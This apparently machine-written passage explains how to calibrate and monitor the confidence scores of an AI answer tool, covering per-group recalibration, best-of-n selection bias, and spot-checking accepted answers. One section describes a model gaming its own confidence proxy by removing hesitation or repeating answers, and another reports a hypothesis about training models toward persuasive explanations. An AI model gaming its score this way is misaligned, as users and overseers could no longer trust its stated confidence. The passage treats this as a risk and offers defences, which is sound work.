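With the original costs, the tool would now check all 500 answers, at a cost of 500. A builder who knew the two accuracies would accept the definitions, at an expected total cost of 200, and check the deadlines, at a cost of 100, saving 200. If an error cost 5, the threshold would be 0.80 and the tool would accept everything. Someone who asks only about deadlines would then get wrong answers 40% of the time, even though the tool stated a confidence of 0.88.

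The remedy is to measure calibration separately for groups where it could differ, such as question types, languages, and prompts with or without the user's opinion. A builder with enough labels can fit a recalibration function for each group. Small groups need a compromise between their own function and one shared across groups, because a function fitted to ten labels may be worse than the shared one.

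Users also differ, even when they see the same confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. An automatic check may therefore be worthwhile for new staff at a confidence level where experienced staff could decide for themselves.

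### Selecting the most confident answer

A tool may generate several answers to a question and show the one with the highest confidence. This selection can make the confidence poorly calibrated, even if it was well calibrated for single answers.

Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 90% of answers get a high score, and 90% of those are right. On hard questions, only 10% get a high score, and 30% of those are right. If the tool gives one answer per question, 500 answers score high and 420 of them are right, so the correct confidence for a high score is 0.84.

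Now the tool generates ten answers per question and keeps the one with the highest score. Nearly all 500 easy questions get a high-scoring answer, and 450 of these are right. But about 326 hard questions now get one too, and only about 98 of those are right. Accuracy at a stated confidence of 0.84 falls to 548/826 = 0.66, because each extra attempt at a hard question is another chance for a wrong answer to score highly. Users cause the same problem if they reword a question until the answer passes the threshold.

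As with early stopping, the builder should fit and test the recalibration function on answers chosen in the same way as in use.

Choosing among groups of questions carries a similar risk. Suppose ten types of question all have an accuracy of 0.85, and the builder labels 20 answers of each. On average, the highest accuracy measured among the ten types will be about 0.96. If the builder starts accepting answers of that type automatically, the average loss will be 1.5 per answer, compared with 1 for checking. Labeling a new sample of answers of the chosen type would give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

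### Training a model against its own score

Training a model to raise its confidence score is a stronger form of selection. It rewards anything that raises the score, whether or not the answer improves. If a probe's score depends on hesitation in the text, the model can raise it by removing the hesitation without correcting any errors.

Agreement is just as easy to exploit. In the example, the average agreement rate is 0.815 and accuracy is 0.74. A model trained to repeat its answers could reach an agreement rate of 1 while its accuracy stayed at 0.74. The average proxy gap would then widen from −0.075 to −0.26, and neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy could detect its errors.

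Training can also target human confidence. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that models may write overly convincing explanations because people prefer long, detailed ones and developers train models on those preferences.

A builder can reduce the risk by keeping the deployed confidence score out of the training objective and refitting the score on new labels after any training. If labels are available during training, the builder can instead use a reward based on the Brier score to train the model's stated confidence. This reward is lower when the stated confidence exceeds the model's accuracy.

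### What to record and recheck in use

For each answer, the tool should store the raw score, the displayed confidence, the versions of the model, prompt and recalibration function, the type of question, and whether the answer was accepted, checked or deferred. If a person made that decision, the answer they gave before seeing the tool's is also worth recording for a sample of cases. Without it, nobody can tell whether seeing the tool's answer corrected a person's mistake or caused one.

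In ordinary use, people mainly check answers below the threshold, so the accepted answers, where overconfidence does the most harm, get almost no labels. The builder should send a random share of accepted answers for checking. If the example tool handles 1,000 questions a day, checking 5% of the 500 answers in its top group gives 25 labels a day, or 250 in ten days. The number needed depends on the size of the gap the builder wants to detect. Complaints can't replace this sample, because users may never notice the most convincing errors.

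Calibration needs a new check after any change to the model, prompt, sampling temperature, reasoning budget or retrieved documents, or to who uses the tool or what they ask. The share of answers at each confidence level can give an early warning without labels. If the top group shrinks from 50% of answers to 41%, something has changed, and the builder needs to label a new sample. A change in the harm from errors or the effort of checking can move the threshold for accepting an answer. This requires no new labels if the calibration is already known at the new threshold. But if the threshold moves from 0.90 to 0.75, the decision depends on calibration in the middle group, and the builder may have checked only the top group.
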